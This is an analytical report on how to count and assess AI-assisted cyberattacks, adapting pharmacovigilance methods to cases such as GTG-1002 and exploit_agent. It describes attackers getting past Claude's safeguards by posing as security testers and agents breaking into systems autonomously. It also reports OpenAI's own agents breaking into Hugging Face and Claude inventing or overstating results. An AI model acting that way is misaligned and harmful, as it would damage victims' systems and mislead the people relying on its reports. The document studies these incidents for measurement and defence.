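ATT&CK has no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack by itself, decides in real time where to go next, or acts without human intervention. This is why the espionage campaign looked ordinary when the researchers counted its techniques. A case series that uses ATT&CK codes therefore needs a separate field for autonomy.

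The 832 accounts also cannot be counted as 832 cases under the four-part definition, because some may have had no target and one group may have used several accounts. Because Anthropic anonymised the data, outsiders cannot check either point or match the accounts to incidents reported elsewhere.

### The AI Hacking Incidents ledger

Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, built a public dataset from published reports to find out how much attackers use AI and which tools they choose (Miessler, 2026, *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*). The dataset, *AI Hacking Incidents*, held 289 cases by 17 November 2026, going back to January 2023. Each entry is one operation that an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has described, and in which someone states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI.

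Miessler grades the evidence for AI use at three levels:

- "Confirmed" (146 cases) means that the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, and has evidence such as telemetry, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model.
- "Strong" (110 cases) means that a credible firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as code that a model appears to have written.
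- "Suspected" (33 cases) means that AI use is plausible but the evidence is thin, second-hand, or no more than the attacker's own claim.

By this wording, the exploit that Google found would be graded "strong" if the coding patterns were the only evidence. The OECD entry, however, describes its AI origin as "confirmed" by several such indicators. Anyone combining the two sources would have to regrade the case from the evidence, because they use "confirmed" differently.

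A "confirmed" grade also doesn't show whether the attack worked or whether AI made a difference to it. PromptLock called a model, one kind of evidence Miessler accepts for his highest grade, but it had no known victim.

A case can also be "confirmed" without a second party having checked the account. The ledger has a single independent publisher for 201 cases, two or more for 57, and only an incident database for the remaining 31. At least 89 of the 146 confirmed cases therefore lack a second independent publisher, since at most 57 can have one. In these cases, readers mostly have to trust a company's description of its telemetry, even if the telemetry itself is excellent evidence.

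The reports name a model in 119 cases, or 41 per cent, so at most 119 can help check the evaluation of a particular model. The usable number is smaller still, because the ledger includes frauds that no cyber range tests, such as the deepfake video call that deceived staff of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong and a romance scam with AI-generated pictures of Brad Pitt. The autonomy labels class the AI as running on its own in 25 cases, as semi-autonomous in 67 and as assisting a human in 197. Someone who wants to check a test of autonomous hacking would start with the 25 and then look at what evidence each source had that the AI ran on its own.

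Miessler expects errors and invites corrections, and the ledger changes often. His announcement of 18 November gave a total of 286, while the copy of the ledger dated 17 November gave 289. Researchers who use the ledger should keep a dated copy.

### One campaign, five outlets

*The Wall Street Journal*, *The Register*, *Axios*, *The Guardian* and the Associated Press all reported the espionage campaign in November 2025. All five stories rest on Anthropic's announcement, so the right entry is one case with one first-hand source and five references, rather than five incidents. The AI Incident Database similarly groups 34 reports under a single incident number.

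*Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (EMA, 2017) describes how drug regulators handle duplicate reports. Software first searches for reports with similar patients, medicines and reactions. A person then checks whether the matches describe the same event. If they do, staff merge them into a master case that keeps every original reference number, so that anyone can trace or undo the merger. For cyberattacks, the search could compare the attackers, the model, the targets and the dates of activity. It should allow for different names, because security companies often name the same group differently.

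Duplicate reports are common enough to matter. In one American set of 141 reports linking quinine to low platelet counts, researchers identified 20 per cent as duplicates. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) merged a similar share of its candidate AI agent incidents, 115 of 602. EMA warns that statistical screening can flag a drug and a reaction after as few as three reports, so one or two duplicates may create a false signal.

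Duplicate reports can also make a single claim look corroborated. In the earlier invented example, one report raised the probability that the evaluators were wrong from 5 to 34 per cent. If the analyst mistook a newspaper's retelling for a second, independent report of the same quality, that probability would rise to 84 per cent without any new evidence.

Merging reports requires care because details can change in retelling. *The Register* wrote that the spies tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. *CyberScoop*'s opening paragraph said Anthropic claimed that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. EMA advises staff to seek clarification when reports conflict and, if they cannot get it, to include both versions in the case narrative. In this case, the analyst can check Anthropic's own account.

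The record should hold both the date an incident was detected and the date it was made public. The AI Incident Database dates the campaign to 13 November 2025, when Anthropic published its findings, but Anthropic had detected the activity in mid-September. An analyst comparing the campaign with an evaluation needs the September date, because activity detected in September cannot have involved a model released in October.

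Automatic grouping can split one event into several or put unrelated articles under the same event. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. A thorough investigation published a month after an attack could therefore appear in the monitor as a second attack. The OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) groups articles about the campaign with several about how Anthropic measures political bias in Claude. They came out on the same day and concerned the same company.

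EMA tells staff to treat two drug reports as separate when they cannot tell whether the reports describe the same event. For cyber cases, it would be better to calculate any total twice, once with the doubtful pairs merged and once with them counted separately. Related but distinct attacks, such as two operations by the same group a month apart, should remain separate cases but be linked.

### Attempts, demonstrations and agents without attackers

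Some events belong in the series, but in a separate column from completed attacks by malicious users. One is a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. According to *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (Otto, 2026), OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents worked together on the intrusion, and the company blamed a systemic failure of security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend).

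| Event | Malicious user | Real target | Result | Column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | Yes | Yes | A few break-ins succeeded | Completed misuse |
| DeepSeek agent's attacks | Yes | Yes | The agent failed | Attempted misuse |
| Exploit stopped by Google | Yes | Not yet | No mass attack took place | Attempted misuse |
| PromptLock | No | No | A working prototype | Demonstration |
| Hugging Face break-in | No | Yes | The agents got in | No malicious user |
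| Probing of Epoch AI's site | No | Yes | No access to private data | No malicious user |

Attempts need their own column because calculating a success rate requires a count of failures. Checking the earlier prediction about Kimi K3.1 Pro and small company networks, for instance, requires recorded failures. A series limited to completed attacks would make every agent look as if it never failed, while adding attempts to the completed attacks would exaggerate the harm. Within this column, the Google case differs from the DeepSeek one because Google intervened before the mass attack, so the case is not a failure by the AI.

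Researchers choose the conditions of a demonstration, as evaluators do for a test, so using PromptLock, a ransomware prototype from NYU researchers, to confirm an evaluation would mean checking one laboratory result against another. The OECD monitor has an entry for it, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), which notes that the software had caused no actual harm. A count of every entry on AI and ransomware would include it alongside real attacks.

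An intrusion without a malicious user can be better evidence of capability than many criminal cases. The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can get into a real organisation's systems without a human attacker guiding them, which is close to what a cyber range is supposed to predict. However, like a range score, it is not evidence of uplift, and it doesn't show whether public safeguards stop criminals. Epoch AI's three events arose from an evaluation, and incidents like them could become more common because companies run more tests, even if criminals lost interest in AI.

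## Judging whether AI caused what a report describes

An intruder can use an AI model during a break-in that would have succeeded without it, so someone has to judge what AI contributed to each incident in the case series. Drug-safety specialists face a similar problem when a patient takes a drug and then develops a rash, because the drug may not have caused it. They judge each case individually, which they call causality assessment. Two of their most common methods are a scored questionnaire and a set of verbal categories.

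### Ten questions or six categories

The questionnaire comes from *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981). An assessor answers ten questions with "yes", "no" or "do not know", and each answer is worth between −1 and +2 points. A total of 9 or more makes the reaction "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

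Suppose a patient develops a rash two days after starting an antibiotic. The timing adds 2 points. The rash fades when the patient stops the drug (dechallenge), which adds 1. The case gets 1 more point because several published reports describe the same reaction, and 1 more because a nurse recorded the rash. The total is 5, or "probable". Ruling out other causes, such as an infection, raises the total to 7. It reaches 9, and the reaction becomes "definite", only if the rash returns when the patient takes the drug again (rechallenge).

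The other method is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. The assessor considers much the same evidence but, instead of adding up points, chooses one of six categories: certain, probable, possible, unlikely, conditional or unassessable. "Conditional" is a temporary category for cases in which someone is still looking for more information. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, point out that the guidance is deliberately loose, so the choice of category depends heavily on the assessor's experience.

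### How often assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues asked two doctors and four pharmacists to assess 63 published cases, first with conventional definitions of terms such as "definite" and "probable", and six weeks later with the questionnaire. Pairs of assessors agreed on 41 to 57 per cent of the cases when using the definitions and 83 to 92 per cent when using the questionnaire.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report kappa, which is 0 when assessors agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

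kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two assessors agree on 71 per cent of cases and would agree on 25 per cent by chance, kappa is (0.71 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.61. In the 1981 test, kappa rose from a range of 0.21–0.37 to 0.69–0.86.

Later tests were less encouraging. LiverTox, a reference work on liver injury from the US National Institutes of Health, cites a 2008 study in which two reviewers applied the questionnaire to 225 suspected cases. They agreed on only 45 per cent, and kappa was 0.17, compared with 0.71 for a scale designed for the liver. Mouton and colleagues had four experienced assessors judge 48 hospital cases. Kappa was 0.61 with the WHO-UMC categories and 0.27 with the Liverpool tool, a flowchart adapted from Naranjo's questions. The sample was small, but the result gives little support to the idea that a more explicit procedure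 always produces more agreement.

The verdict also varies with the rules used to reach it, as *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017) notes after comparing ten sets of rules on the same 44 cases. *Causality assessment of adverse drug reaction* (Pradhan, Lavallée and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 21 tools and found none that everyone accepts, though it rated Naranjo's the most comprehensive and easy to use.

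In the 1981 test, the question about alternative causes produced the most disagreement, and it is also the hardest to answer about AI's role in a cyberattack. Of the four assessors in the hospital study, one leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely", whichever method they used. Two people should therefore assess each cyber incident independently, and the record should keep both answers. Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that assessors who agree may still both be wrong.

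Using a language model to judge causation doesn't solve this problem. In *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (2026), a small medical model's answers to Naranjo's questions about timing, alternative causes and objective evidence matched those of human assessors only 53 to 64 per cent of the time. A larger model might do better, but the case report would still have the same gaps.

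### Translating the questions

Nine of Naranjo's ten questions have some counterpart in a cyberattack. The exception is the question about placebos, which he and his colleagues included for use in trials.

| Question about the drug | Yes / no | Question about the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | Have investigators already documented attacks of this kind with AI? |
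| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 / −1 | Do the model's logs match the intrusion, with the requests coming first? |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug? | +1 / 0 | Did the attack stop after the company banned the account? |
| Did it return when the patient restarted? | +2 / −1 | Did the attack resume when the attacker regained access? |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 / +2 | Would existing tools or a skilled person have been enough? |
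| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 / +1 | None |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | Did the account make enough requests to explain the activity? |
| Did it vary with the dose? | +1 / 0 | Did the attack speed up or slow down with use of the model? |
| Has the patient reacted to a similar drug before? | +1 / 0 | Has the same group used AI in a similar attack before? |
| Is there objective evidence? | +1 / 0 | Has anyone examined logs, malware or the attacker's server? |

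Timing is the test of causation that applies best to AI incidents. If an agent sent a command to a victim's machine, the AI company's records and the victim's logs should both show it at about the same moment, and coincidence is an unlikely explanation for such a match. The model cannot have caused an intrusion that began before the attacker's first request to it, although it may have helped with what came later. Comparing the two sets of logs is difficult in practice because the company usually has one and the victim the other.

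Dechallenge, or removing a suspected cause to see whether the effect stops, is much weaker evidence for AI incidents than it is in medicine. A doctor can often stop one drug and change nothing else. An AI company that bans an attacker may also warn the victims and the police, as Anthropic did in the ten days after it discovered the espionage campaign. If the attack then stops, the warnings may be the reason. An intrusion can also continue after the attackers stop using AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) mentions evidence that the attackers handed their access to other teams, who might not have needed Claude.

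Nobody can ethically restart an attack on a real victim to see what happens. Attackers sometimes resume an attack themselves by opening a new account, but investigators learn little from this unless they know what the attackers were using in the meantime. Under LiverTox, assessors can award the 2 points for rechallenge without a test if the link between drug and reaction is well known and a test would be unethical. No link between an AI model and a type of intrusion is well enough established yet to justify doing the same.

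Dechallenge, rechallenge and the question about dose are much less informative when the attacker can switch models. One company's records may show that use fell to zero on the day of the ban, while the attacker's total use of AI stayed the same. If the attack continued, investigators could conclude that it didn't depend on that company's model, but not that it didn't depend on AI. An attacker also can't be banned from a model that runs on their own machine. Timing and objective evidence remain more useful because they concern what a model did at a particular moment, not what would have happened without it.

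The question about alternative causes needs the most rewriting. In medicine, usually only one of the alternatives is the cause, such as an antibiotic or an infection when a patient has a rash. But an AI agent often works by running ordinary hacking tools, so the tools are part of the AI explanation as well as an alternative to it. A skilled person with enough time could also have carried out most of the attacks in the case series, so a strict assessor would take off a point almost every time. A more informative question is whether the same attackers, with the same tools but no AI, could have attacked as many targets in the same time.

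LiverTox also warns assessors not to confuse an alternative cause with a risk factor. A missing security update on a server is a risk factor, because it makes a break-in easier for any attacker, with or without AI.

### Three verdicts instead of one

Applied literally, the translated questionnaire gives the espionage campaign 3 points. The campaign gets 2 for timing, 1 for the volume of requests and 1 for the records that Anthropic examined, and loses 1 because skilled people could have broken into some of the same targets. The other answers are "no" or "do not know" and add no points. A score of 3 makes AI only a "possible" cause, even though Anthropic traced the activity to particular accounts on its own service.

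The low score results from combining doubts about different things. There is little doubt that the attackers used Claude, more doubt about how much of the work it did, and a great deal about whether they would have failed without it. A better form would keep these questions apart:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Was AI used? | **Certain:** logs, recovered prompts or software that calls a model tie AI to the attack. **Probable:** indirect traces, such as the style of the code, point to AI. **Possible:** AI fits the facts, but so do other explanations. **Unlikely:** another explanation fits better. |
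| How much of the work did it do, at each stage? | **None.** **Assistance:** it gave advice or wrote code for a person to use. **Supervised action:** it acted, and a person approved the main steps. **Independent action:** it acted without anyone's approval. |
| Would the attack have failed without it? | **Yes.** **Reduced:** it would have been slower or smaller. **No:** it would have gone much the same way. |

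An assessor can also answer any of the three questions with "conditional" if someone is likely to supply the missing evidence, or "unassessable" if nobody is likely to. Each answer needs a sentence on the evidence behind it and the name of whoever provided that evidence.

The answers to these three questions can vary independently. An agent may do nearly all the work in an attack that its operator could have carried out by hand. In another attack, AI may write only one piece of code, but the attack may be impossible without it. The grades in the AI Hacking Incidents ledger, such as "confirmed" and "strong", cover only the first question. An analyst checking a cyber range result needs the second, how much of the work the AI did. An analyst checking a claim about uplift needs the third, whether the attack could have happened without AI.

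The form gives quite different results for two well-known reports of autonomous attacks. One is Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign by attackers it calls GTG-1002. The other concerns exploit_agent, a system Google described on 16 November 2026.

| Question | GTG-1002 | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI used? | Certain, if Anthropic describes its records accurately | Certain for the system, probable for the break-ins |
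| How much of the work did it do? | Mostly supervised action | Independent action up to the break-in, conditional after that |
| Would the attack have failed without it? | Reduced | Conditional |

### GTG-1002

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code that divided each operation into small tasks. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

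The evidence that the attackers used AI comes from the accounts themselves, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic's full report contains no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, which other companies could look for in their own logs. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes one critic of the report, Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, who wanted to see logs and asked why the attackers got so much more out of the models than he and other users did.

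Anthropic says in the report that it informed the authorities and industry partners, shared information with affected organisations where appropriate, and published the case to help others strengthen their defences. It doesn't explain why it left out the indicators, though it could have good reasons, such as protecting victims or concealing how it detects attackers. Some of those it notified may be able to confirm parts of the story, but a reader who has only the report can't.

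On the second question, Anthropic's best-known figure is its estimate that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently. Anthropic inferred this from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity. At its peak the campaign produced thousands of requests, often several per second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of it analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a person.

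These observations are good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction, but weaker evidence for the percentage, because ordinary software can also send several requests a second. Ordinary software also did some of the work that people did not do. The attackers' framework kept track of each operation, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. An estimate of the AI's share should count that work separately from the humans' work and the model's.

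The unit of the 80 to 90 per cent figure is also unclear. In one example in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the percentage measured time, Claude's share in these examples would be at least 86 per cent and could be as high as 99. PC Gamer noticed that the figure refers to "tactical operations" in the full report but to the whole campaign in Anthropic's shorter announcement. The campaign also included choosing the targets, which people did. The announcement originally gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second, a large error in one of the main pieces of evidence for autonomy. Anthropic corrected it a day later but did not change the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent.

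An AI's share of the activity in an attack can be larger than its share of what the attack achieved, because a count of its requests includes work that produced false findings. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results.

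The form grades each stage separately instead of giving a single percentage. People chose the targets. Claude then surveyed the victims' systems almost on its own, which counts as independent action. It needed a person's approval before it exploited a flaw, used stolen credentials to move further into a network or decided which data to take, so most of the later work was supervised action. The announcement estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign, and the rest of the campaign depended on those few decisions.

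The attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools, and Anthropic describes them as well resourced, so they could presumably have broken into a handful of organisations without AI. Working on about 30 at once by hand would have taken many more people or much more time. "Reduced" is therefore the most plausible answer to whether the attack would have failed without AI, but this is a judgement, because nobody has a record of what the group achieved before it used Claude.

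Bob Rudis of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence told reporters that AI speeds things up for a tiny fraction of attackers and probably lowers their labour costs, but doesn't meaningfully change the threat. Anthropic also emphasises labour, writing that agents can now do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. The two disagree mainly about how much cheaper labour matters, and events since then favour Anthropic on that point. In August 2026, GreyNoise itself tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, apparently with exploits built by language models, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

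### exploit_agent

Google's evidence came from an exposed server that attackers had used to prepare their operations. Investigators found exploit_agent there, a system connected to several AI models, some commercial and some run locally. It was built to study security updates for popular web software, work out which flaws they fixed, and attack systems that still had those flaws. Victim data on the same server suggested that the attackers were mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google inferred the attackers' language from comments in the code and did not name a group or a state.

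The "first" in that headline refers to Google's claim that there was no human in the loop at all. Anthropic had already called GTG-1002 the first documented large-scale cyberattack without *substantial* human intervention. Riley notes that as recently as September 2026, Google had said it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, was more precise in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026). She called the case the first example Google had identified of attackers using language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the exploit and using it to gain unauthorised access.

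Her description doesn't cover what happened after the break-in. The server also held scripts for exploring victims' networks and guessing passwords, but scripts can run with or without an AI agent controlling them. People also had to install the system, connect it to the models and presumably decide which websites to attack. "No human in the loop" therefore describes how the attacks ran once someone had set them up, which is still more autonomy than in GTG-1002.

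A system designed to call AI models, found on an attacker's server, is very direct evidence of AI use. It is less certain that the AI caused the break-ins, because the attacker could have stolen the data with the password-guessing scripts on the same machine. To rule that out, investigators would need records that connect a particular exploit to a particular victim. Google may have such records, since Vanderlee speaks of unauthorised access. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious when he commented on the findings for Information Age. He described a system "set up" to go from a published fix to an *attempted* break-in.

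This difference matters because AI-written exploits often fail, so evidence that a system wrote and launched exploits does not show that it gained access. Two flaws in the programming language PHP became public on 21 October 2026, when the developers released fixes. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

The evidence in the two cases has nearly opposite strengths. Anthropic could see what its model did, minute by minute, but little of what happened on the victims' side. Google had the attackers' software and some of the data they had stolen. Software shows how an operation was supposed to run, but logs are needed to show how it did run, including how often a person stepped in when something went wrong.

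On the third question, one detail suggests that AI wasn't always necessary. The attackers had a script for removing rival attackers' webshells, which are hidden programs that give an intruder control of a web server. They evidently expected to find servers that someone else had already broken into, so at least some of their targets could probably have been breached without AI, unless the rivals were using it too. But speed may have been decisive for other targets, because attackers can use a flaw only until the owner installs the fix. Otto, Riley and Information Age don't report how many victims there were or how quickly the system worked. Google could still supply both figures, so "conditional" is a better answer than "unassessable".

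Banning accounts would have revealed little in this case, because the operator could have switched to another commercial model or relied on the local ones. Neither Otto nor Riley names the models, so their descriptions of the case can't be used to check any particular model's evaluation.

### When the developer is the witness

Anthropic has conflicting commercial interests in how people see GTG-1002. An account of Claude doing the work of a team of hackers advertises what Claude can do. In the same report, Anthropic advises security teams to use AI for defence and mentions that its own investigators used Claude extensively. Rudis said bluntly that hype is good for business. But Anthropic also discloses that attackers got past its safeguards by pretending to be security testers, which is bad publicity.

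The passage about invented findings deserves more trust than most because it makes the product look less capable. The 80 to 90 per cent estimate calls for more caution, since it makes the product look more capable, depends on judgement, and rests on records that only Anthropic has. Inventing the campaign itself would have been a considerable risk for the company, because the authorities and organisations it says it contacted could have contradicted it. The conflict of interest therefore weakens the answer to the first question only a little, but weakens the answers to the other two much more.

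It also affects how far a company generalises. Anthropic writes that the case probably reflects how attackers use other advanced models too, but acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used. The claim may well be true, and Google's later findings are consistent with it, but Anthropic could not have established it from its own records.

Google's position is different because it develops AI models and also sells security services. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group listed its sources as its own research, Gemini models and the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. A serious new threat may bring customers to Mandiant, whichever company's model the attackers used. The critics also have interests, since Tentler and Rudis both work for security companies.

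The reports are still worth using despite these problems, because they often contain the only evidence. An assessor can reduce the problem by separating what a company recorded from what it estimated. For example, Anthropic recorded that Claude received several requests a second, but estimated that it did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Outsiders could test the estimate without Anthropic making any indicators public. Anthropic could give two independent reviewers a random sample of the attackers' sessions, ask them to mark whether a person, the model or ordinary software decided each step, and publish the share of steps decided by each, along with the reviewers' agreement (kappa).

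## Estimating how many incidents go unreported

Assessors can judge only the incidents that someone reported. Drug-safety researchers have measured underreporting many times. They search a group of patients thoroughly for drug reactions, then check how many of those reactions were reported to the regulator.

### How much drug reporting misses

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the drug reactions found by intensive searches with those reported spontaneously. The median study found that 94 per cent of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the results ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

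That range makes it hard to correct a count for unreported cases. If 82 per cent of reactions go unreported, each report stands for between five and six reactions. At 94 per cent it stands for about 17, and at 98 per cent for 50. Ten reports could therefore mean about 56 reactions at the lowest rate or 500 at the highest, and neither rate would be unusual.

Doctors report serious drug reactions somewhat more often, but not reliably. In general practice, a median of 80 per cent of serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95 per cent of all reactions. In hospitals, the median was 95 per cent even for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives an extreme example from Canada, where there were 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin, over six years. Only 4 per cent were reported to the national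 monitoring programme.

The searches also miss some reactions, as doctors do. If they mostly miss mild ones, which doctors also tend not to report, the real gap is wider than these figures show.

### Why witnesses stay silent

In 1976 W.H.W. Inman, a pioneer of pharmacovigilance, blamed doctors' underreporting of adverse drug reactions on what he called their "deadly sins". In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) looked for these reasons in 65 later studies.

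| Inman's reason | What stops the doctor | Studies that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not knowing how to report, or which reactions count | 86% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest | 85% |
| Complacency | Believing that only safe drugs reach the market | 46% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 45% |
| Legal worries | Fear of a lawsuit | 29% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing | 28% |
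| Money | Expecting payment for a report | 22% |
| Fear | Worry about harming the patient, relationships or confidentiality | 11% |
| Ambition | Saving cases for a publication of one's own | 3% |

The percentages are shares of studies, not of doctors or of missing reports. *Sins and Risks in Underreporting Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Due, 2024) treats the 28 per cent for indifference as roughly one reporting failure in four, which the figure doesn't support. The studies also rely on health workers' self-reports. *Attitude survey of adverse drug-reaction reporting by health care professionals* (Belton) found that fear of liability, fear of looking foolish and ambition did not seem to discourage reporting in the European Union, but doctors who fear a lawsuit may not admit it in a survey.

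Later researchers added another reason, insecurity, the belief that nobody can be certain a particular drug caused the reaction. It appeared in 34 per cent of the studies and best fits the victim of a cyberattack. A company's staff may find the stolen files and the attacker's commands, but they can't see which tools the attacker used to write those commands, so they might report the break-in fully without mentioning AI.

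Many victims don't report even the break-in, since disclosure can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. The FBI could estimate how many victims of one ransomware group, Hive, had come forward, because its agents spent seven months inside the group's control panel and could identify victims there, as The Record's *We hacked the hackers* describes. The Justice Department (2023) said Hive had more than 1,500 targets in over 80 countries. According to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023), the FBI's director estimated that only 20 per cent of the victims had reported a problem to law enforcement during the operation.

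The control panel served the same purpose as the intensive search in a hospital, because it revealed victims whether or not they came forward. But ransomware victims know they have been attacked, since the attacker demands money. Victims of espionage may never find out, so their reporting rate is probably below 20 per cent. The 20 per cent figure also measures reports to the police, many of which never become public.

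AI companies have reasons not to report incidents. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) lists organisational hesitancy and a lack of incentives among the barriers to reporting. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse incident records that developers keep internal.

Inman's list has no equivalent of the attacker, who is often the only person certain that AI was involved and wants to hide it. Skilled attackers can disguise their requests or spread them across several companies' models. If they run an open-weight model on their own machine, they leave no provider telemetry. Education and simpler forms might persuade a busy doctor to report, but they would not get these cases reported.

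Even a published incident may not reach a database that relies on the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures, warns that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. They can easily miss an attack on a small firm if only a local newspaper covers it in a language other than English.

### The test against California's collision records

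No one appears to have measured the reporting rate for AI-assisted cyberattacks. The nearest test concerns self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, and penalises those that don't. Abraham and colleagues treated these reports as the closest available approximation to the truth and compared them with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come from media reports.

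The comparison covers January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, although the paper counts 85. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 means they had no linear relationship. One series therefore accounts for only about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Late news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by two months raised the correlation to just 0.199, and no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant.

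Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month in each series into one of six phases of risk, such as "Rapid Expansion", according to the number of incidents and the trend. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.062, or almost no agreement beyond chance. Three of the five abrupt shifts in the collision record had no counterpart in the database.

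Empty months account for part of the disagreement. The full media series starts in July 2014 and contains 75 incidents, with none in 57 per cent of months. In the comparison period, 54 per cent of months (46) were empty, and the method automatically labelled them "No Evidenced Occurrence". California's record had no months with that label, so the two series could not agree in any of the 46. In the other 39 months, the phases matched about 13 times, compared with about eight matches expected by chance. Agreement was therefore slightly better in months when the database contained incidents, but still poor.

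The two series also measure different things. The database includes crashes outside California, such as the 2018 Arizona crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and crashes of Teslas that a human driver was supervising. California's record includes minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. A list of notable crashes can therefore differ from a list of all collisions without missing any serious ones. The test shows that the number of media-reported incidents was a bad guide to the number of collisions, but not what share of serious crashes the database missed.

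Reading the reports worked better than counting them. Abraham and colleagues identified three turning points in California this way: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, an incident in June 2022 that showed Cruise had begun operating there, and the accident in October 2023 that led to Cruise's withdrawal. But they already knew the industry's history, so it is uncertain whether experts could do the same for a type of incident they knew less about.

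The warning about counts also applies to cyberattacks, probably more strongly. Even a crash on a public street involving one of a few licensed companies may not reach the database, whereas a break-in happens out of sight and the victim may want to keep it secret. But 0.123 is not a suitable estimate for cyber incidents, because records of AI misuse draw on provider telemetry and the work of security firms as well as the press, and there is no compulsory record of AI-assisted attacks to compare them with.

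A random survey could supply part of the missing comparison. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* describes interviews with randomly chosen registered charities and businesses of all sizes. Because interviewers approach the organizations, such a survey can pick up break-ins that victims noticed but never reported. It would still miss the ones they never noticed, and most respondents would have no way of knowing whether the attacker used AI.

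### How likely silence is

Even a guessed reporting rate lets us work out how much a lack of reports means. Suppose, using invented figures, that victims notice half of all AI-assisted attacks, someone confirms the use of AI in a fifth of those, and half of the confirmed cases become public. An attack then has a 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 per cent, chance of producing a public report.

If 20 attacks take place and each has the same independent chance of a report, the probability that none of them produces one is

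0.95^20 ≈ 0.36.

If each attack independently has a 5 per cent chance of being reported, 20 attacks would produce no reports more than a third of the time. The largest number of attacks compatible with no reports at the 95 per cent level is 58, the largest *n* for which 0.95^*n* is at least 0.05. With 59 or more attacks, the probability of no reports would be below 5 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the reporting rate:

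| Chance that an attack produces a report | Probability of no reports from 20 attacks | Most attacks compatible with no reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 298 |
| 5% | 36% | 58 |
| 20% | 1% | 13 |

If a fifth of attacks became public, the proportion of Hive's victims that went to the police, a year without reports would be fairly good evidence that attacks were rare. If only 1 per cent did, it would be almost no evidence. An analyst with no reports can't tell whether attacks are rare or just rarely reported, so the reporting rate has to be estimated from other evidence.

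The calculation also assumes that attacks are reported independently of one another. Suppose instead that a single group carried out all 20. The group is equally likely to be careless, so that each attack has a 10 per cent chance of being reported, or so careful that none is ever reported. The average reporting rate is still 5 per cent, but the probability of no reports rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^20, or 56 per cent. A lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence about attacks that only a few groups could carry out.

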